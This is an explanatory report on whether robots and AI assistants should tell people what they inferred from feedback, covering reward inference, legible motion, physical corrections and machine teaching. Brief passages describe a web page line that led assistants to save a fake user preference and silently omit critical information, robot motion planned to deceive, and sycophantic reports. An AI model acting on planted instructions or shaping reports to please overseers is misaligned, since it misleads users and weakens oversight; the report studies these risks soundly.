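# Should learning systems report back what they inferred from each piece of feedback?

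## What does it mean for a learning system to report what it inferred?

A learning system reports its inference when it shows the person who gave it feedback what it concluded from that feedback. Feedback can be a choice between two options, a push on a robot's arm, a demonstration, an edit to a draft or a passing remark. None of these fully states what the person wants, so the system has to infer it and can be wrong. Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot pushes it off a rug. The robot might conclude that the owner wants rugs left alone, or that it should keep away from the cat asleep on this one. A report would let the owner correct a mistake immediately, instead of discovering it later from the robot's behaviour, if at all.

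Several fields study this question and use different terms for the same things. In this report, the *learner* is the robot, assistant or model that changes in response to feedback. The *overseer* is the person who gives the feedback and is responsible for how the learner interprets it, and a *teacher* is an overseer who is trying to teach a particular task. An *inference* is what the learner concludes the overseer wants, and a *report* is any signal, in words or behaviour, that shows the overseer that inference.

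*A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes the underlying problem as a gap between what a robot has learned and what the human thinks it has learned. In its running example, a person shows a robot arm how to insert one leg of a chair and expects it to insert the others. The person cannot tell from the lesson alone whether the arm will insert those legs or break them.

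### Feedback as evidence

Much of the research starts from a *reward function*, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it fits what the overseer wants. In its simplest form the rule is a weighted sum of *features*, which are measurable aspects of behaviour such as height above a table:

$$R(\xi) = \theta_1 f_1(\xi) + \theta_2 f_2(\xi) + \dots$$

Here $\xi$ is a stretch of behaviour such as a path, each $f$ is a feature and each $\theta$ is a weight. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) uses seven features for a self-driving car, including its speed, its distance from other cars and its alignment with the road. A cautious passenger and an impatient one can care about the same features but weigh them differently, so the car has to infer the weights, although it can measure the features.

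It does so from choices. People usually pick the option they prefer, but they slip, and they slip more often when the options are close. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard description of this, gives the probability that someone picks option A over option B as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function of the difference in reward. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of choosing the better option is 0.5 when the two are equally good, 0.88 when their rewards differ by 2, and 0.98 when they differ by 4. $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. In a small pilot, Basu and colleagues estimated it at 1.6 when people only compared two drives and at 5.65 when people also named the feature that decided their choice. For a reward difference of 1, this raises the chance of choosing the better option from 83%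 to more than 99%. Some of the gain may come from easier comparisons, since the system that asked about features also picked pairs of drives that differed in fewer of them.

The learner then updates its *belief*, the probabilities it gives to the different things the overseer might want. Using Bayes' rule, it multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability that a person with those wishes would have made this choice, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

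Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, extended this scheme from comparisons to many other kinds of human behavior around a robot. They treat each act as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody has listed the options. For example, someone who hits the off switch could have done nothing. The robot can therefore compare the path it was about to follow with the one where it stops partway and stays still, and infer that the person gives the interrupted path the higher reward. Demonstrations, spoken instructions and physical corrections can be treated the same way. Researchers still use this approach, for instance in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

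The scheme also shows where misreadings come from. A comparison gives no information about anything the two options share. If both paths end at the goal, for example, the choice doesn't show whether the person cares about reaching it. When the options are only implied, the learner has to guess what they were. Jeon and colleagues call this risky, because a wrong guess can lead to a worse inference about the reward.

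### A worked example

A robot that carries cups across a kitchen shows its user two paths, one low and slow, the other high and fast, and the user picks the low, slow one. The chosen path scores 0 on both height and speed, the rejected path scores 1 on both, and $\beta = 1$. The robot considers three hypotheses: the user wants the cup carried low, wants it carried slowly, or is indifferent to both. A user who wants it low puts a weight of −2 on height, so the low path beats the high one by 2 points and the user picks it with probability 0.88. A user who wants it slow puts the same weight on speed and picks that path with the same probability.

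| What the user wants | Weights (height, speed) | Prior | Probability of this choice | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A low path | (−2, 0) | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.352 | 0.44 |
| A slow path | (0, −2) | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.352 | 0.44 |
| Indifferent | (0, 0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.804, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The robot has learned only that the user is probably not indifferent, and nothing about whether the user cares about height or speed. Entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is, falls only from 1.52 bits to 1.42. Repeating the question does not help the robot distinguish "low" from "slow". After ten identical choices, the probability of indifference is below 0.001, and the other two are at 0.50 each.

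Now suppose the robot adds one sentence: "You seem to want the cup low or slow, and I can't tell which." The user answers that speed was what mattered. If a user who wants it slow gives this answer 95% of the time, and anyone else gives it by mistake 5% of the time, the probability of "slow" rises from 0.44 to 0.94. The robot could instead have asked a better question, offering a choice between a low, fast path and a high, slow one. If the user picked the high, slow path, the probability of "slow" would rise to 0.77. Both methods can reduce this kind of ambiguity, though here the report does so more quickly.

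A report also lets the user point out a missing feature, which no comparison can do. Bayes' rule only redistributes probability among the hypotheses the designer listed. Suppose the user picked the slow path because the fast one was noisy, but the robot has no feature for noise. The robot cannot arrive at the right answer, however many choices the user makes. A user who reads "low or slow" can reply "neither, it was the noise", so at least somebody knows that a feature is missing.

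Real choices are usually more ambiguous than this one. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that a single physical correction to a robot changes many features at once. They instead hold the robot's motion constant while the person rearranges the scene, so that only the moved object can explain the edit. The ambiguity is greater with text. Developers usually train chat assistants by having people choose between answers and fitting a large statistical model, called a *reward model*, to predict those choices, commonly with the same Bradley–Terry rule. Two answers can differ along thousands of dimensions. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, treat this as part of the "inversion problem", the difficulty of inferring what people had in mind from what they do.

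### What a report can convey

The kitchen robot could report its current belief ("you want the cup low or slow"), how the last choice changed that belief ("I now think it less likely that you don't mind either way"), or what it is still unsure about ("I can't tell whether height or speed mattered"). A system can report any one of these without the others.

In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021) express a robot's belief and uncertainty as two numbers for each feature: the average value the robot would produce if it ran now, and the spread around that average. Their example robot puts away dishes. Its expected stacking distance is 0 with a spread of 0, so it has settled where the dishes go. Its expected carrying height is 0.5 with a spread of 0.3, so it is still unsure how high to carry them. A report that gave only the averages would make the robot look equally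 sure of both. The kitchen robot would also hide its uncertainty if it announced "you want the cup low", a conclusion to which it gives a probability of 0.44.

A system can sometimes help by reporting only what it is unsure of, because a demonstration can look the same whether the teacher neglected a feature or considered it unimportant (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026, *Robots That Know What to Ask*). In a later study, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the same researchers had a simulated robot name the feature it was unsure of before it asked for a choice. Among 12 participants, the extra sentence improved the reward function the robot learned and lowered the workload people reported. The researchers supplied the correct feature every time, so the result shows that an accurate sentence helps, but not how often a robot would produce one.

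Only a report of how the system's beliefs changed ties an inference to a particular piece of feedback. A report of its current beliefs combines the effects of the latest choice and every earlier one, so an overseer who disagrees with it cannot tell where the error arose. But a single piece of feedback often changes very little. If an estimate rises from 0.40 to 0.44, that is hardly worth interrupting anyone for, although fifty such steps in the wrong direction would be.

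### Stored, stated and enacted inferences

A report in words can be accurate about one part of a learner and wrong about another. The *stored* inference is whatever the learner retains, such as a set of probabilities, a line in a memory file, or a change in a neural network's weights. The *stated* inference is what it tells the overseer. The *enacted* inference is the one its later behaviour reflects. A *faithful* report matches what the learner actually learned, as shown by later behaviour or by tests on the model.

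In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026), a user asks a chat assistant to polish an email that happens to mention a peanut allergy. The assistant stores the allergy correctly, but when the user asks for a Thai dish in a later session, it recommends pad thai with crushed peanuts. To measure how often assistants recall a preference but fail to act on it, Feng and colleagues tested 16 systems on 1,000 user preferences. They asked about each preference directly ("Do I have any seasonal allergies?") and, in a separate session, set a task in which it ought to matter, such as planning a spring picnic. Even the best system, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could recall. The systems did worst on preferences about health and therapy. The scoring may be somewhat harsh, because an answer had to take better account of the preference than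 the same model's answer without any memory, and some tasks may have left little room for improvement. The gap is still large, so an assistant that correctly reports a preference may still fail to act on it.

The opposite failure occurs when a learner stores an inference and acts on it without telling the user. In *Remembered as Brief* (2026), the user asked for a summary of a web page that contained one line addressed to AI assistants. In every trial, that line led two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V4 Pro, to save "prefers very short answers and does not want warnings" as the user's own preference. Afterwards, 93% and 84% of their respective answers to everyday questions left out a critical item, nearly always without any sign that something was missing. The user had never expressed the preference, and nothing in the answers would have led them to suspect that the assistant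 had stored it.

A trained model may have no memory file to consult. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to leave garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar out of its cooking, without telling it about a ban. The share of dishes for which it avoided all five rose from 4% to about 90%. Agarwal then asked it to list ingredients that a traditional chef would use and it would avoid. Before training it named 0.48 of the five on average; afterwards it named 0.16 or 0.07, depending on the training method. This seems to be partly because training suppressed the words themselves, since the model also stopped mentioning these ingredients when it described how other people cook. Although the model could not produce the rule, it could describe its behaviour case by case. When Agarwal asked which ingredients it would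 use in a particular dish, its answers matched its later recipes 87.8% of the time, against 77.4% for a guess based on how often it avoided each ingredient overall.

Behaviour is also an imperfect check. If the kitchen robot takes a low, slow path tomorrow, the user will be satisfied whether it learned "low" or "slow", until an obstacle forces it to give up one of them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes this pattern in a robot arm that people corrected with typed instructions over five stages. A correction could fix the motion immediately, but a later change in the surroundings could expose a new misalignment.

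### Channels, and the case for and against

A learning system can report what it inferred in at least five ways. A robot can move so that an onlooker can tell what it is trying to achieve. It can also choose questions whose options differ only on what it is still unsure about. The system built by Wojtowicz and colleagues prints its inferences after each choice and lets the person confirm or edit them. Researchers can take readings from inside a model or train it to describe what it has learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) takes the second approach, and its method recovers an acquired behaviour but misses the condition that triggers it. Finally, a chat assistant can notify the user when it adds to or changes its memory of them.

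The case for reporting is that a misreading is easiest to fix just after it happens, while the overseer still remembers what they meant and before the learner applies the mistake to new situations. One worry is the burden of reading and checking each report. The 2023 review by Habibian and colleagues cites work in which denser feedback helped people understand the situation better but took more mental effort. Another worry is *sycophantic confirmation*, in which the learner shapes its report to please the overseer instead of to match what it learned. A third is *false reassurance*, in which the overseer approves a plausible report without noticing that it is wrong, and then trusts the learner more than the report justified.

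## Can a robot show what it has learned by the way it moves?

Suppose someone asks a robot arm for "that cup" when two cups stand close together. The arm has to infer which one the person means. If it reaches straight for its choice, the person may not know which cup it has picked until the hand is nearly there. If it instead swings wide of the other cup, the person can see the choice early enough to stop a mistake.

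Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two easily confused properties of motion. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. The straight reach is more predictable, while the wide swing is more legible. The terms come from handwriting, since people scribble in a diary in their usual style but take more trouble over a note that someone else has to read.

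### How an observer infers the goal

The model assumes that people expect robots to move efficiently. Efficiency needs a cost function $C$, such as the length of the path. If the hand started at $S$ and has now reached $Q$, the observer gives each possible goal $G$ a probability

$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto P(G)\,\frac{e^{-C(S \to Q)\,-\,V_G(Q)}}{e^{-V_G(S)}}$$

Here $C(S \to Q)$ is the cost of the path so far, $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of going from $Q$ to $G$, and $V_G(S)$ is the lowest possible cost of going from $S$ to $G$. A goal is probable if the path so far would be an efficient start towards it. The cost of that path is the same for every goal, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The goals' probabilities therefore differ according to how much nearer the hand has come to each goal.

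The legibility score averages the probability of the true goal $G^*$ over the whole motion:

$$\text{Legibility} = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \text{path up to } t)\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

The weight $f(t)$ can be the time remaining, so that early clarity counts for more than late clarity.

Suppose the two cups are 40 cm in front of the hand, one 10 cm to the left of its centre line and the other 10 cm to the right. The robot reaches for the right-hand cup, with a penalty of one point for every 5 cm travelled. Halfway along the straight path, the hand is 20.6 cm from the right cup and 25 cm from the left. The difference is worth 0.88 points, which the logistic curve from the Bradley–Terry model converts to a probability of 0.71 that the robot is reaching for the right cup. If the path swings out to 15 cm right of the centre line, the probability at the same stage is 0.91.

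| Distance forward | Weight | Straight path | Path that swings right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 3 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 20 cm | 2 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 30 cm | 1 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Legibility score | | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The swing adds about 5 cm to a reach of 41 cm, but the observer is more confident after seeing a quarter of the motion than they would be after seeing half of the straight path.

The most legible path depends on the scene. If there is a third cup in the middle, the most legible path to it is straight, because veering to either side would suggest a neighbouring cup. Near an obstacle, the most legible path can pass closer to it than people expect, because that makes the goal clearer.

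### Do people read the motion as the model predicts?

A robot can mostly show what it has learned by the way it moves, though the effects are small. In *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) recruited 432 people online to watch a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reach for one of two objects. Some viewers stopped the video as soon as they knew the goal. The legible paths averaged 6.75 on a score that rewarded correct and early answers, compared with 5.73 for the predictable paths and an expected 2.5 for random guessing. The choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

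Other viewers imagined the reach first and then rated how well the video matched it. Overall, the path meant to be predictable scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, but it did not score higher for HERB. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach and got five different answers. One person thought it would move one joint at a time, and another thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The model needs a measure of what an observer counts as efficient, and people don't agree on that for an unfamiliar machine.

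Exaggerating a movement also helps only up to a point, and the formula doesn't capture that limit. Dragan and Srinivasa measured a path's cost by squared speed, and with that cost the calculated legibility keeps rising however far the hand swings out. When they tested seven degrees of exaggeration on 297 people, legibility rose up to a moderate degree and then levelled off. Another 90 people watched only the first half of a reach. Those who saw the most exaggerated version were less confident about the goal than those who saw the moderate one, and more inclined to think that the robot was heading for neither object. The planner therefore has to limit how far it departs from the expected path.

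*SLOT-V* (2022) describes a later variant of the method that projects the path and the goals into the observer's field of view before calculating legibility, since a swing that is obvious from above may be invisible from the front. *Through the Clutter* (2024) moved legible planners from simulation to real robots to test whether clutter on the table makes the motion harder to read. Legibility's effect on teaching is less clear. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites evidence that legible motion can draw more informative feedback from people, but describes its effects on the kind and quality of that feedback as largely unexplored.

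A robot that can calculate which motion makes its actual goal look likely can do the same for a false goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends this mathematics to deception.

### From goals to reward functions

A robot can easily convey which cup it will pick up. But it more often learns a set of weights from feedback, such as how far to trade speed against safety, and one reach reveals little about those. Usually, a robot infers a person's reward function from the person's behaviour. To help robots convey what they have learned, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) reversed these roles in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, so that the person infers the robot's reward function and the robot chooses the situations in which to demonstrate its behaviour.

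Huang and colleagues assume that the person updates a belief about the robot's weights by Bayes' rule, just as a learner does from a person's choices. The robot adds examples one at a time, each time choosing the situation that most raises the probability of its true weights. To do this, it needs a model of how likely people would think a given behaviour is under a given set of weights. A perfect reasoner would reject any weights for which the behaviour shown was not exactly optimal, and one driving scene was enough for such a viewer. Real viewers can't judge so finely, and the model that worked best for them assumed that they reject only weights whose ideal path would be far from the one shown.

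The test used a simulated car on a three-lane highway with one other car, in 21,216 variations. The main experiment included 161 people who passed an attention check. They watched the examples, then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new scenes and rated their confidence. Confidence in a wrong answer counted against them. Examples chosen with the best model of human reasoning beat the single example chosen for a perfect reasoner, but they did not reliably beat scenes chosen at random.

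The reason was that the examples left out some manoeuvres. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it always merged in front. When the right answer was to merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. People's scores barely correlated with the number of examples (0.03), but correlated strongly with a measure of whether they had seen the relevant manoeuvre (0.83). Once Huang and colleagues added the missing manoeuvres, the chosen examples did beat random ones, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, before any correction for the number of comparisons).

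This is modest evidence that people can infer a reward function from well-chosen motion, and stronger evidence that a badly chosen demonstration can mislead them. The researchers set the car's weights themselves instead of having people teach it, so the results don't show whether a teacher would notice that the car had learned the wrong weights.

### Answering a push with a new path

Feedback and report are closest when a person pushes a moving robot arm. A conventional arm treats the push as a disturbance. It gives way like a spring, then returns to its old path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, instead had the arm treat the push as evidence about the reward function.

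The arm starts on the best path under its current weights, $\xi_r$. When the person pushes, it bends that path smoothly in the direction of the force to estimate the path the person would have preferred, $\xi_h$. It then compares the feature totals $\Phi$ of the two paths, adjusts its weights and plans again:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\big)$$

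The constant $\alpha$ sets how much the robot learns from one push. If the bent path has more of some feature, that feature's weight goes up.

All this happens during the task, so the rest of the robot's motion shows the person how it interpreted the push. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a person pushes a robot away from one obstacle, and the new path also avoids a second obstacle further on. An observer can see that the robot took the push to be about obstacles in general. If it had only copied the push, it would have made a local detour and carried on towards the second obstacle.

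A person can also feel the robot's plan in the way the arm resists a push. Losey and colleagues planned each new path from the original start, although planning from wherever the person had moved the arm would have saved computing time. They did this because an arm whose path always begins at its present position never resists. With resistance, the person can feel where the arm is heading and judge whether it needs another push.

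A study with ten people compared the learning arm with a conventional one. The arm carried a cup too high, at an angle that would spill it, or over a laptop, and participants corrected it by hand. The learning arm needed less force and less time to correct. When asked whether the robot had understood what they wanted, participants gave the learning arm 5.1 out of 7 and the conventional arm 1.7. They could tell that the learning arm had learned something, but not what, and they found it no easier to anticipate than the conventional arm. One participant said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode" and do things correctly.

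### When a push changes more than the person meant

Because one push changes several features at once, it can teach the robot something the person never meant. Say a person presses a coffee cup down towards the table and accidentally tips it slightly. The bent path scores 0.4 higher on closeness to the table and 0.2 lower on keeping the cup upright. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the robot adds 0.2 to the first weight and subtracts 0.1 from the second. It will now carry the cup lower, as the person wanted, but also take less care not to spill. Losey and colleagues call this *unintended learning*.

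Their remedy, first published in 2018, is to update one feature at a time. The robot assumes each push is about a single feature, picks the one that changed most and updates only its weight. In the coffee example, it would add 0.2 for closeness to the table and ignore the tilt. A person who wants to correct both can use separate pushes. In a simulation where the user kept accidentally pulling the cup towards themselves, they had to correct the robot that updated everything at an average of 5.24 moments, compared with 3.56 for the one-feature robot.

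Twelve people then tried both rules on a real robot arm. When the cup's height and angle both needed correcting, the one-feature rule produced weights closer to the right ones. When only the height was wrong, the rule protected the angle, which was already right, but left the height further from the ideal. In both tasks, the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction with this rule, and people felt less need to undo what it had learned. The researchers told participants which features the robot knew about and which rule it was using, information a household user would lack.

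The one-feature rule also fails if the robot has no feature for what the person cares about. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a person pushing a robot arm to keep a cup upright when the arm can represent only distance from the table. A standard learner changes the weight on distance, and its motion begins to oscillate. In the paper's proposed fix, the robot estimates how well any of its hypotheses explains the push and learns little if none of them does. This prevents the wrong lesson but tells the person little, because the arm carries on much as before. The person can't tell whether it failed to understand the push or didn't respond to it.

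Interpreting each push separately may be a mistake, because people often need several pushes to make one point. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) has the robot reason about connected pushes together. If a robot changes its path after the first push, the new path may therefore show what it inferred from only part of the correction.

### Touch and augmented reality

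Some of what a robot has learned, especially its uncertainty, doesn't show in its path, so researchers have tried adding a separate signal. *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning* (2021) puts a soft tactile display around the robot's arm, where the teacher is already holding it. A wristband could carry the same signal, but it would separate the signal from the task and might take more mental effort to interpret. In *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (2022), the display conveyed the robot's uncertainty in real time as people guided the arm, so they could find and reteach the part of the task it was unsure of.

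An exoskeleton needs no added display to show the wearer what it has learned. The review by Habibian and colleagues describes a leg exoskeleton that adjusts its gait to the wearer's preferences, so the wearer feels each change in their own walking.

Augmented reality overlays computer graphics on a view of the room, so it can show a robot that isn't physically present. *RUMI* (2026) is a system for recording demonstrations with a hand-held gripper instead of a robot. As the teacher moves the gripper, a virtual arm shows the posture the real robot would need to copy the motion, so the teacher can avoid motions beyond the robot's reach. The virtual arm shows what the robot can do, but not what it has concluded from the demonstration.

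*Training Humans to Teach Robots* (2026) comes closer to a report on learning. In simulation, the researchers compared demonstrations that all completed the task but differed in path, timing or angle of contact. These variations cut the success rate of robots trained on them by an average of 70 percentage points, an effect that checking whether each demonstration worked would not have revealed. The researchers then used results from deployed robots to create augmented-reality guidance for new teachers. In a controlled study with 20 novices, robots taught by the trained group had success rates 63 percentage points higher at moving blocks and 55 points higher at a longer task, even after the guidance was removed. Two months later, the trained group still led by 24 points on one new task and 39 on another. The guidance showed people how to demonstrate well in general, but not how the robot had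 interpreted any particular demonstration, so it would not reveal whether the robot had misunderstood what they wanted.

### The same path from different rewards

People are quick to see learning in a robot's behaviour, even when there is none. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, examined 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot learned nothing from the interaction, but its scripted movements, prompt responses and gaze made it seem to adapt. Teachers exaggerated their actions and adjusted their timing as if it were learning. Conversely, a robot may update its weights continuously without its teacher noticing until the change is large enough to see.

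Even when a robot's motion has visibly improved, the motion doesn't establish what the robot learned, as with the kitchen robot's low, slow path. Huang and colleagues give the example of a car on an empty highway, which keeps to its lane and the speed limit whether its driving style is aggressive or timid. Similarly, in the one-feature experiment, the two rules left the robot with different weights, but the paths it followed during the task fell short of the ideal by similar amounts.

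Suppose a robot is carrying coffee across a table, with a laptop and its owner both on the right. The owner pushes the arm to the left to protect the laptop, and from then on the robot goes left. It loses one point because the left-hand route is longer. It gains points for avoiding the laptop and for keeping clear of the person, and the weight it has learned for each sets how many.

| What the robot learned | Weights (laptop, person) | Route with the laptop on the right | Route with the laptop on the left |
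|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the laptop | (2, 0) | Left | Right |
| Keep clear of the person | (0, 2) | Left | Left, over the laptop |
| Some of each | (1, 1) | Left | Right |

All three robots pass today's test, but the owner finds out what the second one learned only when the laptop is on the other side of the table and the coffee is above it.

A person can tell them apart by moving the laptop, preferably with an empty cup, and watching what the robot does. This is in effect Huang and colleagues' method, which looks for situations where different reward functions lead to different behaviour. It works only for misreadings that someone has already thought of or that are on the robot's own list of hypotheses.

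## Does seeing the learner's guesses make people better teachers?

A robot that stays still through a demonstration doesn't show its teacher what it has understood, whereas a schoolteacher can watch a pupil's face during a lesson and set a quiz afterwards. If the robot showed its current guess before each lesson, the teacher could use the lesson to correct its mistakes. How much this helps depends on what the teacher already knows about the learner. What the teacher knows is a central question in *machine teaching*, the theory of how to choose lessons for a learner.

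### When a teacher needs to watch

If a learner follows a fixed rule, a teacher who knows that rule and the learner's starting point can calculate what the learner will conclude from every lesson, and so gains nothing from the learner's reports. Chen, Singla and colleagues (2018) point out in *Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* that watching such a learner doesn't reduce the number of lessons needed.

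Seeing the learner's guesses can help a teacher when several conclusions fit a lesson and the learner's choice among them depends on what it believed before. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the learner has to find a hidden shape on a grid from cells marked "inside" or "outside". Suppose it guesses two rectangles when the right answer is one. A teacher who can't see the learner's guesses needs a number of lessons proportional to the area of the first guess, while for a teacher who sees each new guess, the number grows only with the logarithm of that area. Chen and colleagues also had computer programs teach this task to 200 people. People needed fewer examples from a program that took account of their guesses than from one that ignored them, and the difference was largest when they had to go from two rectangles to one.

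Real teachers often know much less about the learner than this. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) considers a learner with limits that the teacher doesn't know about, and explains that without any signal from the learner, the teacher can generally do no better than one who ignores the limits.

In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017), the learner is a simple statistical model whose weights the teacher can't see. The teacher asks for the learner's predictions on a few examples, uses them to build a copy of it, and chooses the lesson that would most improve the copy. Under the paper's assumptions, the number of lessons needed to bring the learner within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the right answer grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for random lessons. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore doubles the number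 of chosen lessons but multiplies the number of random ones by 100.

In theory, the exam can be much shorter if the learner reports its confidence along with each guess, because each answer then reveals more. In one experiment, the learner had to tell handwritten 7s from 9s using 24 features. If such a learner gives its exact confidence in each answer, 24 questions are enough to reconstruct it. If it answers only "7" or "9", the number is on the order of 24², or 576, multiplied by a factor that depends on the precision required.

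A single exam can be enough if the teacher's and learner's representations of the examples match closely, because the teacher can then update its copy of the learner after each lesson. If the learner forgets some of what it has learned, the teacher has to keep examining it. The number of lessons can rise as steeply with less accurate exams as it does with random lessons.

A teacher that misjudges its learner can do worse than one that doesn't try to judge it. In a simulation from *Utility-based Adaptive Teaching Strategies using Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2023), one teacher saw only a learner's first ten actions and assumed the learner was highly rational. It taught no better than a teacher that treated every kind of learner as equally likely, and it did worse with learners that had a full view of their surroundings.

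*Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to a simulated car that infers a reward function from demonstrations. After every five lessons, the teacher tested the car, then demonstrated driving on the type of road where the car fell furthest short. The car improved much faster than with random demonstrations, and nearly as fast as with a teacher that knew its inner workings.

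Kamalaruban and colleagues then made the carpool lane desirable unless police were present. A car that only adds up weighted features can't represent that exception. Each test exposed the same weakness, so the teacher kept demonstrating the same type of road while the car made no progress on it. Overall, the car drove worse than one given random demonstrations.

Much of this theory assumes the teacher can observe the learner often. *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (2023) describes earlier methods for multi-step tasks as allowing unlimited or nearly unlimited responses from the learner. A person who wants to test a robot, however, usually has to stop teaching first.

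### A guess before each demonstration

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, built the test into the lesson. Their robot learns to sort objects into bins by a rule that only the teacher knows. When the teacher picks up an object, the robot indicates the bin it expects the teacher to choose. The teacher then puts the object in the correct bin, and the robot updates its belief. It chooses its guess $\hat a$ and the speed $v$ of its movement as follows:

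$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_\theta P(a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta), \qquad v = v_{\max} \sum_\theta P(\hat a \mid s, \theta)\, b(\theta)$$

$s$ describes the object and bins, $a$ is a choice of bin, and $b(\theta)$ is the probability the robot gives to a set of weights $\theta$. For each bin, the robot calculates how likely a teacher with each set of weights would be to choose it, then averages these probabilities over its belief $b(\theta)$. It indicates the most probable bin and moves faster the more probable that bin is. At a probability of 0.9, it moves at 90% of full speed.

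A correct guess, like the kitchen robot's path, can fit more than one rule. For example, the nearest bin may also have the same shape as the object.

Huang and colleagues modelled an ideal teacher to show why seeing the robot's guesses should help. This teacher has beliefs about what the robot believes. It knows how the robot updates, but not what the robot believed at the start or which features it uses.

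Suppose the teacher thinks the robot either has no initial preference between sorting by distance and sorting by shape, or starts out 90% sure that every object goes in the nearest bin. The teacher thinks the first is ten times as likely, so the probability that the robot is biased is 0.09. The teacher then picks up an object that is nearest to bin 1 but whose shape matches bin 2. An unbiased robot would move towards either bin at half speed, while a biased one would probably move towards bin 1 at 90% of full speed.

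When the robot moves towards bin 1, the direction alone raises the probability of bias to only 0.15. If the teacher also notices that the robot is moving at 90% of full speed, bias becomes almost certain, at least with the small variation in speed used in the simulations. The teacher can then demonstrate with objects that don't belong in the nearest bin.

Huang and colleagues simulated three ways a robot might differ from what its teacher expected. It could start with a strong preference for the wrong weights, lack one of the three features, or learn separate weights for each bin instead of a common rule. Reports led to better lessons only for the robot with the wrong starting preference, which was also the only one that could learn the task. In most of the simulations, however, teachers who received reports judged the robot's performance accurately, while teachers without them significantly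 overestimated it. The most sophisticated simulated teacher had an advantage over people because its list of possible robots always included the real one.

A simpler simulated teacher kept one running estimate of the robot's belief. Huang and colleagues made it ignore any report that agreed with this estimate, because updating on every report could have made an accurate estimate worse.

### What people did with the guesses

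Huang and colleagues next asked 87 people online to teach a virtual character to sort objects into three bins. Objects in an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in an outer ring belonged in the bin that matched their shape. Each person taught the character once without reports and once with them, using as few examples as possible. In the round with reports, the character moved towards its chosen bin and stated its guess, so people didn't have to work out what the movement meant.

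The researchers also measured the gap between each person's estimate of the learner's performance and its actual performance. If someone rates the learner's grasp of a rule at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its true score is 0.5, the gap is +0.3, an overestimate.

| How the learner started | Effect of reports on its final performance | Effect on people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Strong preference for the nearest bin | Better | No significant change |
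| No preference among the possible rules | No difference | More accurate for both rules |
| No feature for shape | Worse | More accurate for the shape rule |

Reports improved how people taught one learner and how well they understood the other. They led people to give the biased learner more examples from the outer ring, where it was making mistakes, and it learned more. The learner with no preference did equally well with or without reports, but with them people were more confident, correctly, that it had learned both rules.

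The learner with no feature for shape could never learn the outer-ring rule. People who saw its wrong guesses gave more outer-ring examples and kept teaching for longer before they accepted that it couldn't learn. The learner ended up performing worse than it did without reports, probably because the extra examples distorted what it had already learned about the inner ring. Kamalaruban and colleagues' teacher made much the same mistake when it kept demonstrating a road the car couldn't learn. People who saw the guesses did understand the learner's limits more accurately, but they were less happy to teach it again.

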